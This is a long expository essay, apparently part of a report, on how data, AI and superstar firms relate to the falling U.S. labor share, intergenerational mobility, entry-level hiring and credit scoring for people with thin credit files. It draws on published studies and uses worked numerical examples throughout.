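The estimate that the analysts' share fell by 5 points assumes that data loses 3 percent of its value a month. The fall would be 23 points at 1 percent a month and about 5 at 10 percent. The formula has only two inputs, so it gives no share of income to a firm's brand or its managers. The owners' 87 percent is not all profit, since they have already paid the staff who built the data sets. The direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size, and investment management is too unusual to represent the whole economy.

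### Superstar firms

Workers' share of national income can fall even if every firm keeps paying its workers the same share of its income. Suppose two bakery chains have equal incomes, and one pays 40 percent to workers while the other pays 70 percent. Together they pay 55 percent. If customers move until the first chain earns 80 percent of the combined income, workers' share falls to 46 percent.

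Autor and colleagues argue that much of the fall in the U.S. labor share came from business moving to "superstar" firms. In their model, a firm's labor share is a constant divided by its *markup*, the ratio of its price to the cost of making one more unit. If the constant is 0.7, a firm that sells at cost pays 70 percent to workers, and one with a markup of 1.75 pays 40 percent. The most productive firms tend to be large and have high markups, so the overall labor share falls when they gain customers, whether through easier online price comparison, network effects, or software that suits large firms best.

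According to U.S. census records, manufacturing workers' pay and benefits fell by 18.5 percentage points as a share of value added (sales minus purchased materials and similar costs) between 1982 and 2012. At the average surviving firm, the share fell by only 0.24 points. Almost all of the drop came from value added shifting toward surviving firms where workers received a smaller share.

This method gives a small workshop the same weight as a car maker when it averages across firms. If a few very large firms replaced workers with robots, the average would hardly change, and the method would count most of the effect as a shift of business between firms. The result is therefore consistent with business moving to firms that already paid workers a small share, but also with the largest firms reducing the share they paid.

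Outside manufacturing, the researchers could only compare payroll with sales:

| U.S. sector | Average surviving firm | Shifts among surviving firms | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | −1.7 | −4.5 | −6.7 |
| Retail | +4.4 | −5.4 | −0.9 |
| Wholesale | +4.7 | −4.6 | −0.1 |
| Services | +1.7 | −0.8 | +0.2 |
| Utilities and transport | +0.4 | −3.3 | −1.8 |
| Finance | +4.9 | −0.8 | +3.3 |

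The figures are in percentage points of sales and cover 1982 to 2012 for the first four sectors and 1992 to 2012 for the others. The totals include firms that opened or closed. In every sector, business moved toward firms with low payrolls relative to sales, as the theory predicts, but payroll's share of sales fell substantially only in manufacturing. In retail and wholesale, which spent heavily on IT and became much more concentrated, the average firm's payroll share rose almost enough to offset the shift. If data drives down workers' share, we would expect the largest falls in those two sectors and in finance.

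The labor share tended to fall most in industries where the largest firms' share of sales rose most, and this link was almost twice as strong in high-tech industries. But rising concentration explains little of the overall fall in the labor share. In manufacturing, the share of sales going to an industry's top 20 firms rose by 0.87 points in an average five-year period. Each point was associated with a fall of 0.228 points in the labor share, so concentration would account for only about 0.2 points of the actual 2.18-point fall.

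### Objections to the superstar account

*Trends in Competition in the United States* (Shapiro and Yurukoglu, 2026) concludes that the evidence on concentration, markups and mergers does not show a widespread decline in competition, and that many of the trends probably reflect "competition in action". One problem with measuring concentration by census industry is that these industries are not markets. *The Myth of Declining Competition* (2026), published by ITIF, a Washington think tank that opposes much antitrust policy, notes that the census puts mobile apps and desktop operating systems in one industry, though they are not substitutes.

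This objection is strongest against people who blame weak competition for the fall in workers' share, and Autor and colleagues mostly do not. In their model, the share falls because tougher competition sends customers to the best firms, and they note that Europe had similar trends with stricter competition authorities.

Using confidential census data on listed U.S. companies, Ren and Zhang find that the rise in market power comes from the labor market, where companies pay workers less than the revenue those workers bring in. For example, the only bakery chain with hourly records could underpay its analysts in this way. If Ren and Zhang are right, the fall in workers' share has more to do with bargaining than with prices.

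Part of the fall also comes from tax law. Since a reform in 1986, many American owners have organized their businesses as *pass-throughs*, whose profits are taxed as the owners' personal income. A surgeon who owns a clinic can take as profit what would once have been salary. *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share* (Smith, Yagan and colleagues, 2022) finds that such shifts from salary to profit explain a third of the fall in the corporate labor share between 1978 and 2017. The share fell from 62.9 to 57.9 percent, according to a Becker Friedman Institute summary, so roughly 3.4 points remain to be explained. Superstar firms and manufacturing account for a larger proportion of the remainder than of the original fall, which supports Autor and colleagues' argument.

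### The latest U.S. figure

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts the labor share in U.S. businesses outside farming at 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Over the previous year, hourly pay grew 0.7 percent after inflation, while output per hour grew 2.4 percent.

A broader measure covers the whole economy but counts only employees' pay and benefits. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) puts it at 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the same quarter and reports that 2026 may be the first year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. The share was 58 percent in 1980, according to Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026). Between 1980 and 2025, corporate profits rose from 7.2 to 11.7 percent of income.

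Measures of labor's share of income differ partly because of how they treat the self-employed. The income of a baker who owns her shop is partly pay for baking and partly profit. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that owners earn the same per hour as employees in their sector and counts that amount as labor income, while the broader measure counts none of their income this way.

Owners keep only part of the income that does not go to workers, because some of it pays taxes and replaces worn-out machines. Suppose a firm takes in $100. It pays $60 to workers, $10 to replace machines and $10 in taxes, and its owners keep $20. Workers get 60 percent of the total but 75 percent of the $80 that workers and owners receive. If the firm then buys computers, which wear out faster, it might pay $57 to workers, $15 for replacements and $10 in taxes, leaving $18 for the owners. The workers' share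 of the total falls to 57 percent, but their share of what workers and owners receive rises to 76 percent.

Tax Foundation's *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income* objects that the recent figures count depreciation as income to owners, and finds that workers' share of net income is within its historical range. It also notes that tariff revenue counts as non-labor income. Depreciation matters especially for data, because servers need replacing every few years. But the objection applies less well to the rise in corporate profits, which do not include depreciation.

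In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, the economist Jared Bernstein accepts the tax adjustment but still considers the decline in labor's share real. He notes that workers used to gain share when unemployment was low, and this time they have not. He also warns that the measure uses average pay. A chief executive's salary counts as labor income, so the labor share can hold steady while most workers fall behind.

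### From profits to households

A household's economic position depends on how much it earns from work and how much it owns. Morgan Stanley estimates that the top 20 percent of U.S. earners hold 87 percent of directly owned shares and mutual funds (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The betrayal behind the data-center backlash*).

| U.S. households | Yearly income from work | Value of shares |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom 40% of earners | $1.8 trillion | $1.7 trillion |
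| Top 20% of earners | $8.3 trillion | $49.8 trillion |

The average household in the top group earns about nine times as much from work as the average household in the bottom group, but owns about 59 times as much in shares. Moving a dollar from wages to profits therefore widens the gap, even if the company spreads the loss evenly over its staff.

These figures sort people by earnings. A retired couple with $3 million in shares and a small income would count among the bottom 40 percent, so sorting by wealth would probably make ownership look even more concentrated. But the figures may leave out shares that a pension fund holds for a teacher. Households over 55 own 79 percent of the shares, and some of their children will inherit them.

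Between early 2024 and early 2026, American household wealth rose by about $21 trillion, half of it from directly held shares. Morgan Stanley calculates that a 4 percent rise in a top-earning household's shares could make up for a 1 percent loss of pay caused by AI. In dollars, a rise of less than 0.2 percent would cover one year's loss, so the bank presumably assumes that people spend only a few cents of each dollar their shares gain.

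Leigh also cites a model by the economist Benjamin Moll and others in which automation raises the return on wealth, and the gains go mostly to those who already have it. Over thirty years, $100,000 grows to about $432,000 at 5 percent a year and about $761,000 at 7 percent, while a family with no savings gets nothing from the higher rate.

### Slower raises at the bottom

Leigh also expects that AI could narrow pay gaps between workers by helping beginners most. U.S. wages show little sign of this so far. Sania Edlich and Torsten Slok of Apollo, an investment company, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, measuring exposure to AI with records of what people ask the AI model Claude to do. Lichtenberg reports that wages, after inflation, grew 6.7 percentage points more slowly after 2023 in highly exposed occupations than in those with little exposure. Employment did not change noticeably.

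| Occupations by pay | Slowdown in wage growth |
|---|---|
| Lowest-paid quarter | 10.7 points |
| Second quarter | 5.4 points |
| Third quarter | 4.0 points |
| Highest-paid quarter | No clear effect |

One explanation is that when a tool helps beginners do the work of experienced staff, more people can do the job, so employers have less reason to offer raises. However, only 11 of the 321 occupations counted as highly exposed. If the breakdown by pay uses only those 11, each pay quarter contains about three occupations on average, and one unusual occupation could change the pattern. The overall slowdown is worth taking seriously, but the differences between the pay quarters are much less certain.

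### How much of this is due to data

Very little of the fall in workers' share of income can be tied to data with any confidence. Autor and colleagues' figures link about a tenth of the fall in manufacturing to rising concentration. In Lashkari and his co-authors' model of French firms, cheaper IT caused about half of the rise in concentration. If the same were true in American manufacturing, and if all of that IT counted as data, data would explain about a twentieth of the fall there. This rough calculation combines results from two countries, ends in 2012, before AI became widespread, and leaves out any effect of data within firms, such as the one in investment management.

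The recent gains in share prices are also hard to attribute to data concentration. Morgan Stanley expects AI-related companies to provide nearly 40 percent of earnings growth in the S&P 500 index of large U.S. companies in 2026 and 2027. But chip makers earn their money by selling hardware and cloud providers by renting it out, and neither needs to hold much data about anyone. Some economists quoted by S&P Global (2026) call AI a leading cause of the fall in labor's share of income since the pandemic, mainly because companies are spending so much on data centers. That effect comes from investment in equipment and would exist even if every firm had the same data.

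The evidence indicates that most of any profit from data goes to households that already own a lot of shares. The same would be true of profit from oil or patents.

### A new class or an old one

Hardly any households are rich in data but poor in other property, or the reverse, so data owners do not form a class of their own. People usually own valuable data indirectly, through shares in companies that hold it, and they buy those shares with the same savings and through the same brokers as shares in a railroad. A family that was rich from steel in 1960 could own part of a search engine company by 2010 without knowing anything about software. The division between owners and non-owners is therefore mostly the same as before.

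Members of what sociologists call the "coding elite" have skills instead of inherited property, but many technology companies pay their staff partly in shares. A programmer who starts with no wealth can become an owner within a few years, and her children then grow up in an owner's household. Hiring at these companies therefore helps determine which families become owners.

Unlike land or machinery, data often comes from a company's customers. A steelworker sells his labor to the mill and knows what he is paid for it. Shoppers supply the purchase data a retailer needs to train its forecasts, but most of them own none of its shares, and any compensation they get comes as a discount or a free app.

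## Getting hired by high-paying firms

Families without savings usually need a well-paid job before they can buy shares. If data-rich firms pay more than other firms and mostly hire the children of well-off parents, data concentration makes it harder to move up. No published study appears to measure this effect directly. The case for it combines economists' measurements of how often Americans out-earn their parents, how much a worker's pay depends on the employer, and whose children work at the best-paying firms. Hardly any of this research includes information about the data a firm holds.

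### Children who out-earn their parents

The best-known estimates of absolute mobility in the United States come from *The fading American dream* (Chetty, Grusky and colleagues, 2017). They compare the pre-tax family incomes of Americans born between 1940 and 1984 with those of their parents, at about age 30. Tax records link more than 10 million children born in the early 1980s to their parents, but no such records exist for the oldest generations. Chetty and colleagues therefore took each generation's incomes from census and survey data, and assumed that family background affected a child's income rank as strongly for those born in 1940 as for those born in 1980.

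For the oldest group the assumption hardly matters, because incomes grew so fast that almost any child could earn more than almost any parent. A child born in 1940 to parents at the 80th percentile (richer than 80 percent of parents) had to reach only the 14th percentile of her own generation to earn more than they did, while a child born in 1980 to similar parents had to reach the 74th.

Overall, 92 percent of Americans born in 1940 earned more than their parents, compared with 50 percent of those born in 1984. The middle and the top fell furthest:

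| Parents' place in the income ranking | Children born in 1940 who earned more | Children born in 1980 who earned more |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 94% | 70% |
| 50th percentile | 93% | 45% |
| 90th percentile | 88% | 33% |

How far absolute mobility falls depends on how one measures income. If one counts taxes and benefits, allows for smaller families and assumes that official figures overstate inflation, it still falls substantially, from 96 to 72 percent.

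Chetty and colleagues then simulated two alternative histories for people born in 1980. In one, the economy grew as fast as it had for the 1940 generation, but the gains were divided as unequally as they actually were, and absolute mobility rose from 50 to 62 percent. In the other, growth was as slow as it actually was, but households divided total output the way they had for the 1940 generation. Absolute mobility then rose to 80 percent, reversing more than 70 percent of the fall. Because the simulation divides all of GDP, not only wages, it includes any income that moved from workers to owners.

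So unequal growth caused most of the fall in mobility. Data could have contributed to unequal growth, but the timing limits how much. Mobility fell most steeply between the people born in 1940 and those born in 1964, who turned 30 in 1994, four years before Google was founded. It then held steady for people who turned 30 in the boom of the late 1990s, and after that it fell again. Large collections of commercial data can only have contributed to this later fall, along with everything else that was making incomes less equal.

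The series ends with people who turned 30 in 2014. A November 2026 report by the consulting firm McKinsey still relies on it, according to EconoTimes' *McKinsey says AI may widen US mobility gaps by race* (2026).

Relative mobility, however, seems to have changed little. Chetty and colleagues cite evidence that children's income ranks depended on their parents' ranks about as much for people born in 1984 as for people born in 1971, even though American companies used far more computers and data by the time the younger group started work. This counts somewhat against the claim about class, although any effect of data might take longer to appear.

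### How much the employer matters

Two bakers with the same skills can earn different amounts because one works for a chain that pays well. Economists estimate that widening gaps between firms account for about two-thirds of the rise in U.S. income inequality, according to *A new way to look at how U.S. firms affect their workers' pay now and in the future*, by the research organization Equitable Growth.

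Pay gaps between firms can grow because firms pay similar people more differently, or because highly paid people increasingly work only with each other. For example, if a bank outsources its cleaning, its average pay rises and the gap between the bank and the cleaning company widens, even if every banker and cleaner earns the same as before.

Economists follow people who change jobs to separate a firm's effect on pay from the worker's. If bakers who move from one chain to another usually get a 10 percent raise, and those who move the other way usually take a similar cut, the second chain pays about 10 percent more for the same baker. This difference is the firm's *pay premium*. A good employer can also help after the worker leaves. Equitable Growth describes research by John Abowd, Kevin McKinney and Nellie Zhao on how a worker's current employer affects her later pay.

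It is unclear whether data-rich firms pay similar workers more than other firms do, because nobody seems to have compared firms' pay premiums with how much data they hold. The indirect evidence is mixed. Pay in U.S. investment management rose as firms adopted machine learning, but companies that hired AI specialists in the 2010s did not produce more per worker, so they had no obvious reason to pay more. High average pay at a search engine company could simply mean that it employs many engineers who would earn a lot anywhere.

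### Whose children work there

*Quantifying the Role of Firms in Intergenerational Mobility* (Dobbin and Zohar, 2023) is the most direct test of the employer's role in mobility. It uses data from Israel to study the *intergenerational elasticity*, which is how much more a child earns, in percent, when the parents earn 1 percent more. The paper splits this elasticity into a part that workers would earn at any firm and a part that comes from the firm's pay premium. The firm's part was 22 percent of the elasticity.

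If the child of richer parents earns $10,000 more than the child of poorer parents, then by this estimate about $2,200 of the difference comes from working at a better-paying firm. Dobbin and Zohar also estimate that about half of that $2,200 arises because high-paying firms hire more skilled people, and richer parents' children tend to have more skills. The remaining $1,100 or so has other causes, such as where the two people live.

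In Sweden, pay differences between the firms where people work account for about a quarter of the link between parents' and children's earnings in midlife. This is mainly because people with more education and higher-status occupations work at better-paying firms. Little of it comes from children joining a parent's employer. Children of better-off parents also tend to work in higher-paying industries such as finance and IT services, which is probably as close as current research comes to connecting data-rich firms to this link.

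Family connections seem to matter more in the United States. About 29 percent of Americans have worked for a parent's employer by age 30, and doing so raises their initial earnings by about 24 percent, mostly because it gets them into better-paying firms. Children of high earners do this more often and gain more from it. If nobody found work this way, the link between parents' earnings and children's initial earnings would be about 12 percent weaker.

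Data-rich firms may employ too few people to change these patterns much. Suppose that they pay the same worker 20 percent more than other firms do, and that 8 percent of people from the richest fifth of families work at one, compared with 4 percent of everybody else. The premium raises average pay by 1.6 percent in the first group and 0.8 percent in the second, so it widens the gap between them by only about 0.8 percent of pay. Pay in shares could add much more over a lifetime. The effect would also be larger if good data let many ordinary firms pay better, not just a few technology companies.

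### First jobs

A person's first employer matters partly because it affects who hires them next. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, economists have watched closely for signs that AI is making first jobs harder to get.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records from ADP on millions of U.S. workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations highly exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

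This doesn't mean that AI destroyed a fifth of these jobs. If employment of young people rose from 100 to 110 in the less exposed occupations and fell from 100 to 89 in the exposed ones, the gap would be 19 percent, though the exposed occupations had lost only 11 jobs. According to a summary on the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026), the gap on the same measure was about 15 percent in July 2025 and comes mainly from companies hiring fewer beginners, not from layoffs.

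Huxiu also lists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's reasons for caution. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and part of it opened before generative AI was widely used. It is larger in ADP's records than in some national surveys. When they also account for changes in each company's overall hiring, the result depends more on the choice of method.

If AI were the cause, the losses should be concentrated at companies that use it. Leigh reports that Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard tested this in Denmark and found that early-career employment fell in occupations exposed to AI, but firms that had adopted chatbots did not account for the decline. In Australia, a government report found that employment outcomes for entry-level workers had mostly held up.

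U.S. survey data are also reassuring. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found that unemployment among recent graduates did not jump in June, July and August 2026, when many of them were looking for work, compared with earlier summers. It also did not rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without a degree. Including people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed made the rate nearly two points higher, but it still did not rise significantly in 2026.

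These findings can all be true at once. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a café is missing from the payroll count of young programmers, but she is not unemployed, so unemployment figures would barely reflect her loss. The café job may hurt mobility more than unemployment does, because five years of serving coffee do not lead to a senior engineer's salary.

Remote work is the main alternative explanation. Beginners are harder to train remotely, so companies with remote staff may prefer to hire people who already know the job. Leigh cites research that attributes most of the U.S. slowdown in youth hiring to remote work, and Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment among graduates in 2026 was higher in occupations where remote work is possible. Many of these occupations are also exposed to AI, since remote work and AI exposure both depend on work done at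 a computer.

The customer-support experiment showed that AI assistants help beginners most, but an employer can use that help to hire fewer beginners. According to Huxiu's article, companies now give AI the tasks on which beginners used to develop judgment, such as searching for information, writing first drafts and filling in tables. An employer that cuts beginners' jobs saves money now, but some other company will later lack an experienced worker.

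How far this widens the class divide depends on who gets the remaining jobs, but payroll records don't show what workers' parents earned. Connections probably matter more when firms advertise fewer openings, since a parent can still recommend a child for an unadvertised job. Research from Finland also suggests that young workers with low-income parents are more likely to lose their jobs, and that they lose more when this happens.

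However, the slowdown is at most indirect evidence about data concentration, because a small accounting firm can rent the same chatbot as a large one and hire one fewer trainee, whether or not either firm has much data.

### Where the jobs are

In Israel, a person's location matters more for the employer's part of the link between parents' and children's earnings than for the worker's own part. This makes sense because people can only take jobs they can reach, and moving is expensive.

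Neighborhoods matter in the United States too. *How Do Neighborhoods and Firms Affect Intergenerational Mobility?* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that the link between parents' and children's earnings is twice as strong between neighborhoods as within them. For example, if children whose parents earned $10,000 more than another couple on the same street went on to earn $2,000 more than that couple's children, then children from a neighborhood where parents earned $10,000 more on average would go on to earn about $4,000 more on average. Growing up among high earners therefore seems to raise children's later earnings beyond the effect of their own parents' earnings, although families choose where to live, and those who can afford an expensive area may differ in other ways.

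Data work has at times been heavily concentrated in certain places, as Hadoop skills were in Silicon Valley. A child in San Jose was much more likely than one in rural Ohio to have a neighbor who could explain a career in data. No one appears to have measured how much such clusters affect children who grow up near them.

Absolute mobility fell less in some places where well-paid office work grew. Between people born in 1940 and 1980, it fell by about 35 percentage points in Massachusetts and New York and by 48 in Michigan, according to Chetty and colleagues. But Montana, which is not a center of data work, also had one of the smallest falls, and the losses in the industrial Midwest probably had more to do with its factories.

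Building data centers in poorer regions does little to spread the jobs. Krugman (2026) points out in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* that data centers use enormous amounts of capital and employ few people. The same money spent on a factory, an office building or a distribution center would employ far more workers. The analysts who work with the stored data can live anywhere with a good internet connection. Krugman also argues that spending on AI is crowding out housing construction and manufacturing, which would lower demand for workers even where nobody uses AI.

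### The argument that AI ends upward mobility

The economist Branko Milanović and the historian Nils Gilman make a much larger claim about AI and the ownership of capital in general in *The End Of Upward Mobility* (2026). It is relevant to data concentration because the owners of the leading AI systems are also among the largest holders of data. Milanović and Gilman begin with a group that Milanović calls *homoploutic*, from the Greek for "equally rich". Its members are in the top tenth of the population for income from work, income from capital, and total income.

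About 3 percent of Americans are in the top tenth for both income from work and income from capital. If the two were unrelated, the share would be about 1 percent. The actual share in Mexico, where the rich mostly do not work for a salary, is below 1 percent. The Italian edition of the essay gives 2 to 2.5 percent for Spain, Italy, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden.

Having both a salary and investments protects a family against a lost job or a bad year on the stock market. Milanović and Gilman report that the group's income from capital averages about $20,500 a person, or more than $80,000 for a family of four, while about 60 percent of American households have almost no capital income.

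Parents in this group pass on their position largely through schooling. *Milanovic, Homoploutia and Credentialism* quotes a passage from Milanović's book describing a cycle in which money buys an expensive education, from pre-kindergarten to graduate school, and the education earns the children more money. Schooling has also let outsiders into the group, because a poor student who gets into a good university can get a high salary, save part of it and become an owner.

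Milanović and Gilman argue that the forty-year period in which the same people had the best jobs and most of the financial income is ending. If AI does the work of lawyers and analysts, families who already own shares will lose a salary but keep the shares. People still studying or saving to join them will lose the means to do so.

Milanović is less certain in *Sketching the new dysto-utopian world with massive presence of artificial intelligence*, an essay on which the joint article partly rests. He writes that the effects of AI are very hard or even impossible to predict. He imagines four classes: people with no work, who live on state payments; service workers whose jobs AI cannot yet do; the homoploutic; and a few thousand extremely rich people. The homoploutic class might grow, because its members can use their salaries to buy shares in the most profitable companies. The essay and the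 joint article therefore differ on whether the same people will continue to have both good jobs and capital, which matters a great deal for upward mobility.

Milanović and Gilman also say that the rise of this class since the early 1980s closely followed a decline in mobility between generations. The evidence for stable relative mobility among Americans born from 1971 to 1984 does not fit this claim well. Sweden does not fit it well either, since it has nearly as many homoploutic people as the United States but usually ranks well ahead of it in studies of mobility.

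Most of the counter-evidence comes from people who were not replying to the essay. Krugman expects AI to slow wage growth without causing mass unemployment, and thinks a model with only workers and capitalists is too simple because neither group is uniform. Payroll records are consistent with his forecast so far, at least for the economy as a whole.

McKinsey projects that automation could remove about 21 percent of current U.S. work hours by 2035, much of it routine work in entry-level jobs. According to EconoTimes, McKinsey projects that employers could stop needing 40 percent of the automation-exposed hours that Black employees work and 41 percent of those that Latino employees work, compared with 37 percent for white employees and 36 percent for Asian employees. AI would support workers in the remaining exposed hours.

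These gaps are small enough that modest changes in the assumptions could remove them. They come from sorting the activities of about 900 occupations, not from observed job losses. Projections for individual occupations differ more. McKinsey expects demand for postal sorters to fall by more than half, and Black workers hold 37 percent of those jobs, about three times their share of the workforce.

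More hopefully, AI might open elite work to more people. David Autor argues in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* (2024) that AI could let workers with moderate training do some medical, legal and programming tasks that now require an expensive degree. If he is right, a nurse could earn more without first spending ten years at university. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, which Autor co-directs, presents this as possible with the right investment, not as a forecast.

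Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarizes a more extreme argument than Milanović and Gilman's. The argument assumes that AI will eventually do all work, including starting companies. Everyone would have equally good AI investment advice and earn the same return, so a family with ten times its neighbor's wealth would stay ten times richer forever. Absolute mobility could be very high, because everyone's wealth would be growing, while relative mobility would be close to zero. The argument leaves out how families spend and divide their money. If four heirs split a fortune and spend freely, it will not keep its lead over one that a thrifty only child inherits.

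The effect on mobility may depend most on what happens to the value of education. Bruenig (2026), in *Three More Thoughts on AI*, points out that physical strength made workers more productive until machines took over much of the heavy work. AI might similarly reduce the value of certain mental skills. Rich parents would then get less for the money they spend on schools and tutors, and a lawyer's daughter might earn no more than a bus driver's son. A family's position would depend less on differences in pay and more on inherited shares.

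## Credit, pay and prices set from personal data

A family that owns no shares and has nobody working at a data-rich firm still deals with companies that hold data about it. A bank uses the data to decide whether to lend, a ride-hailing platform to decide how much to offer a driver, and a shop to decide what to charge. Better data can help both a reliable borrower and her bank, since both want the bank to know that she is reliable. A driver usually loses if a platform learns the lowest pay he will accept. A shopper can gain or lose when a shop learns how much she would pay.

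### How a credit score is built

In the United States, a credit score estimates the chance that a person will fall at least 90 days behind on a payment within two years. Three national credit bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion) collect records of people's loans and card accounts, and a formula calculates the score from each person's file. The formula mainly uses the number of accounts, the age of the file, missed payments, the share of available credit in use, and the mix of loan types. U.S. law forbids lenders to use race in credit-scoring models, and regulation also keeps income out of the score.

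Credit scores usually rise linearly with the logarithm of the odds of repayment, so a fixed number of extra points multiplies the odds by the same amount. Suppose 40 points doubles the odds, and 20 borrowers repay for each one who defaults at a score of 680. The odds are then 40 to 1 at 720 and 80 to 1 at 760. The chance of default falls from 4.8 percent at 680 to 2.4 percent at 720 and 1.2 percent at 760.

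About one in eight U.S. adults had no credit score in 2020, down from more than one in six in 2010. Kambara and Luce (2025), in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*, report that 2.7 percent of adults had no credit record in 2020 and another 9.8 percent had a record too old or too sparse to score.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), where Kambara and Luce work, had earlier estimated that 26 million people had no credit record in 2010. The corrected figure is 13.5 million, because the original data left out people whose files held only closed accounts, debts in collection or student loans not yet due. The original report, CFPB (2015), also found that racial gaps in credit records appear early in adult life and persist.

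### Thin files and noisy scores

A *thin* credit file has few accounts or covers few years. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) used the credit reports of 50 million Americans to test whether credit scores predict repayment less accurately for people with thin files. Lenders never see whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid, so the researchers checked whether rejected mortgage applicants later fell behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans.

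Accuracy here is the chance that a credit score ranks a randomly chosen person who repays above a randomly chosen person who defaults. A coin toss would get 0.5, and perfect ranking would get 1. Accuracy was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. It was 7 percent lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9 percent lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

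Blattner and Nelson tested whether the gap arises because the formula fits the majority better. They built their own models, including machine learning models with 219 variables. They trained separate models for each group and, in another test, gave the groups equal weight. Neither change did much to narrow the gap.

Differences in credit files explained about half of the gap in how accurately default could be predicted. Minority and low-income applicants more often had thin files, past defaults or no mortgage on record, all of which make default harder to predict. Most of the remaining gap was among people who had never seriously missed a payment. Their first default may be harder to predict if their incomes are less steady. A more sophisticated formula would therefore achieve little without more informative data.

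### Equally reliable, but different loans

Suppose a lender rates applicants' reliability on a scale where the average is 50 and most people fall between 30 and 70. It lends to anyone it estimates at 60 or more. Rosa and Dana both have a true reliability of 70. Rosa has had several cards and a car loan over fifteen years, while Dana has had one card for two years. Both files give a reading of 70, but files like Rosa's are typically off by 5 points and files like Dana's by 11. The second error is 2.2 times the first, the same ratio Blattner and Nelson estimate between the errors for minority and other applicants.

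In their model, the lender knows that some files are less accurate, so it combines the reading with the average for all applicants:

estimate = w × reading + (1 − w) × average

Precision is one divided by the squared error. The weight w is the reading's precision divided by the sum of the reading's precision and the average's precision. Reliability varies by about 10 points around the average, so the average has a precision of 1/100, or 0.01. Rosa's reading has a precision of 1/25, or 0.04, so her weight is 0.04/0.05 = 0.80. Dana's has a precision of 1/121, so her weight is 0.45.

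| | Rosa | Dana |
|---|---|---|
| True reliability | 70 | 70 |
| Reading from the file | 70 | 70 |
| Typical error in the reading | 5 | 11 |
| Weight on the reading | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Lender's estimate | 66 | 59 |
| Decision | Approves | Refuses |

The lender has nothing against Dana and has used its information correctly. If another lender accepts her at 7 percent interest while Rosa pays 6 percent, Dana will pay about $131 a month more than Rosa on a thirty-year, $200,000 mortgage, or about $47,000 more in total.

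The readings would not always match the truth as closely as they do in this example. Among many applicants as reliable as Rosa and Dana, the lender would approve about 93 percent of those with files like Rosa's and 42 percent of those with files like Dana's.

A noisy file can also make someone look more reliable than she is. An applicant whose true reliability is 30 would look like a 41 with a thin file and a 34 with a thick one, but the lender would refuse her either way. Noise mainly keeps good borrowers out when lenders turn down most of a group, and mainly lets risky ones in when they accept most of it.

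### How much better scores would change

In the U.S. mortgage market, lenders approved about 35 percent of minority applicants and more than 50 percent of others. Blattner and Nelson estimate that if credit scores were equally precise for both groups, the approval rate for minority applicants would rise by 8 percentage points, closing about half the gap.

For low-income applicants, approvals would rise by only 0.8 points, partly because with better scores lenders would also reject more people they now approve by mistake. According to the paper's summary, disparities for disadvantaged groups would halve, but for approvals this holds only for minority applicants. The low-income figure matters more for the claim about class.

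The estimates may understate the problem because they rely mainly on refinancing applicants, who already own a home. First-time buyers with little credit history may do worse. The statistical method was also weaker for low-income applicants.

Blattner and Nelson also warn that the gap could sustain itself. A person who is refused a loan cannot build a record of repaying it, so their credit file stays thin and the next lender hesitates too. Firms with little data face a similar trap in Farboodi and Veldkamp's model.

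### Who gains from machine learning

Even if a better scoring model cannot make up for thin credit files, it can change what people pay. Suppose 100 borrowers have the same score and 5 will default. A better model might separate them into 50 people with a 2 percent risk and 50 with an 8 percent risk. Lenders would then charge the first group less and the second group more, even though the average risk is still 5 percent.

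*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared traditional and machine learning predictions of default on U.S. mortgages. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the machine learning predictions. In a simple model of the mortgage market, machine learning widened the differences in interest rates both between racial groups and within them.

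A machine learning model could produce different results for racial groups by predicting a borrower's race from other details, or by finding more complicated patterns in the details it is allowed to use. Fuster and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to such patterns, so a rule against using race, or close stand-ins for it, would remove little of the difference.

The study compares racial groups, not income groups, so it is indirect evidence about class. But machine learning also widens the spread of rates within each group, so it separates people of the same race who used to pay the same rate.

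### Rent, phone and bank records

A renter who has paid on time for ten years may have no record of it in her credit file. Diebold (2022), in *Closing the Data Divide for a More Equitable U.S. Digital Economy*, notes that credit bureaus usually leave out rent, utility and phone payments. Privacy law also prevents the federal housing department from reporting public housing tenants' payments without their consent. A 2020 report by the department, cited by Diebold, found that reporting tenants' full rent history made their credit scores more accurate and benefited them.

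Bank statements are another source, provided that the borrower can get them to the lender. *AI-BAAM* (2025) describes software that assesses small Malaysian firms with thin files in four steps:

1. It reads the date, description, amount and balance of each transaction in a bank statement.
2. It checks that the statement is genuine.
3. It maps who pays the firm and whom the firm pays, across several accounts.
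4. It compares the money coming in with the money going out.

A bakery that has never borrowed can use its bank statements to show that its customers pay regularly and that it has enough left each month to cover loan payments.

In Kenya, lenders have used mobile-money records in place of credit files. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a study of M-Shwari, a service that offers small loans by phone. About 34 percent of eligible people took a loan, mostly in addition to other credit. When their income fell, borrowers were about 6 percentage points less likely to go without something essential. This is good evidence that such loans help people through a bad month, but not that they help anyone move up economically.

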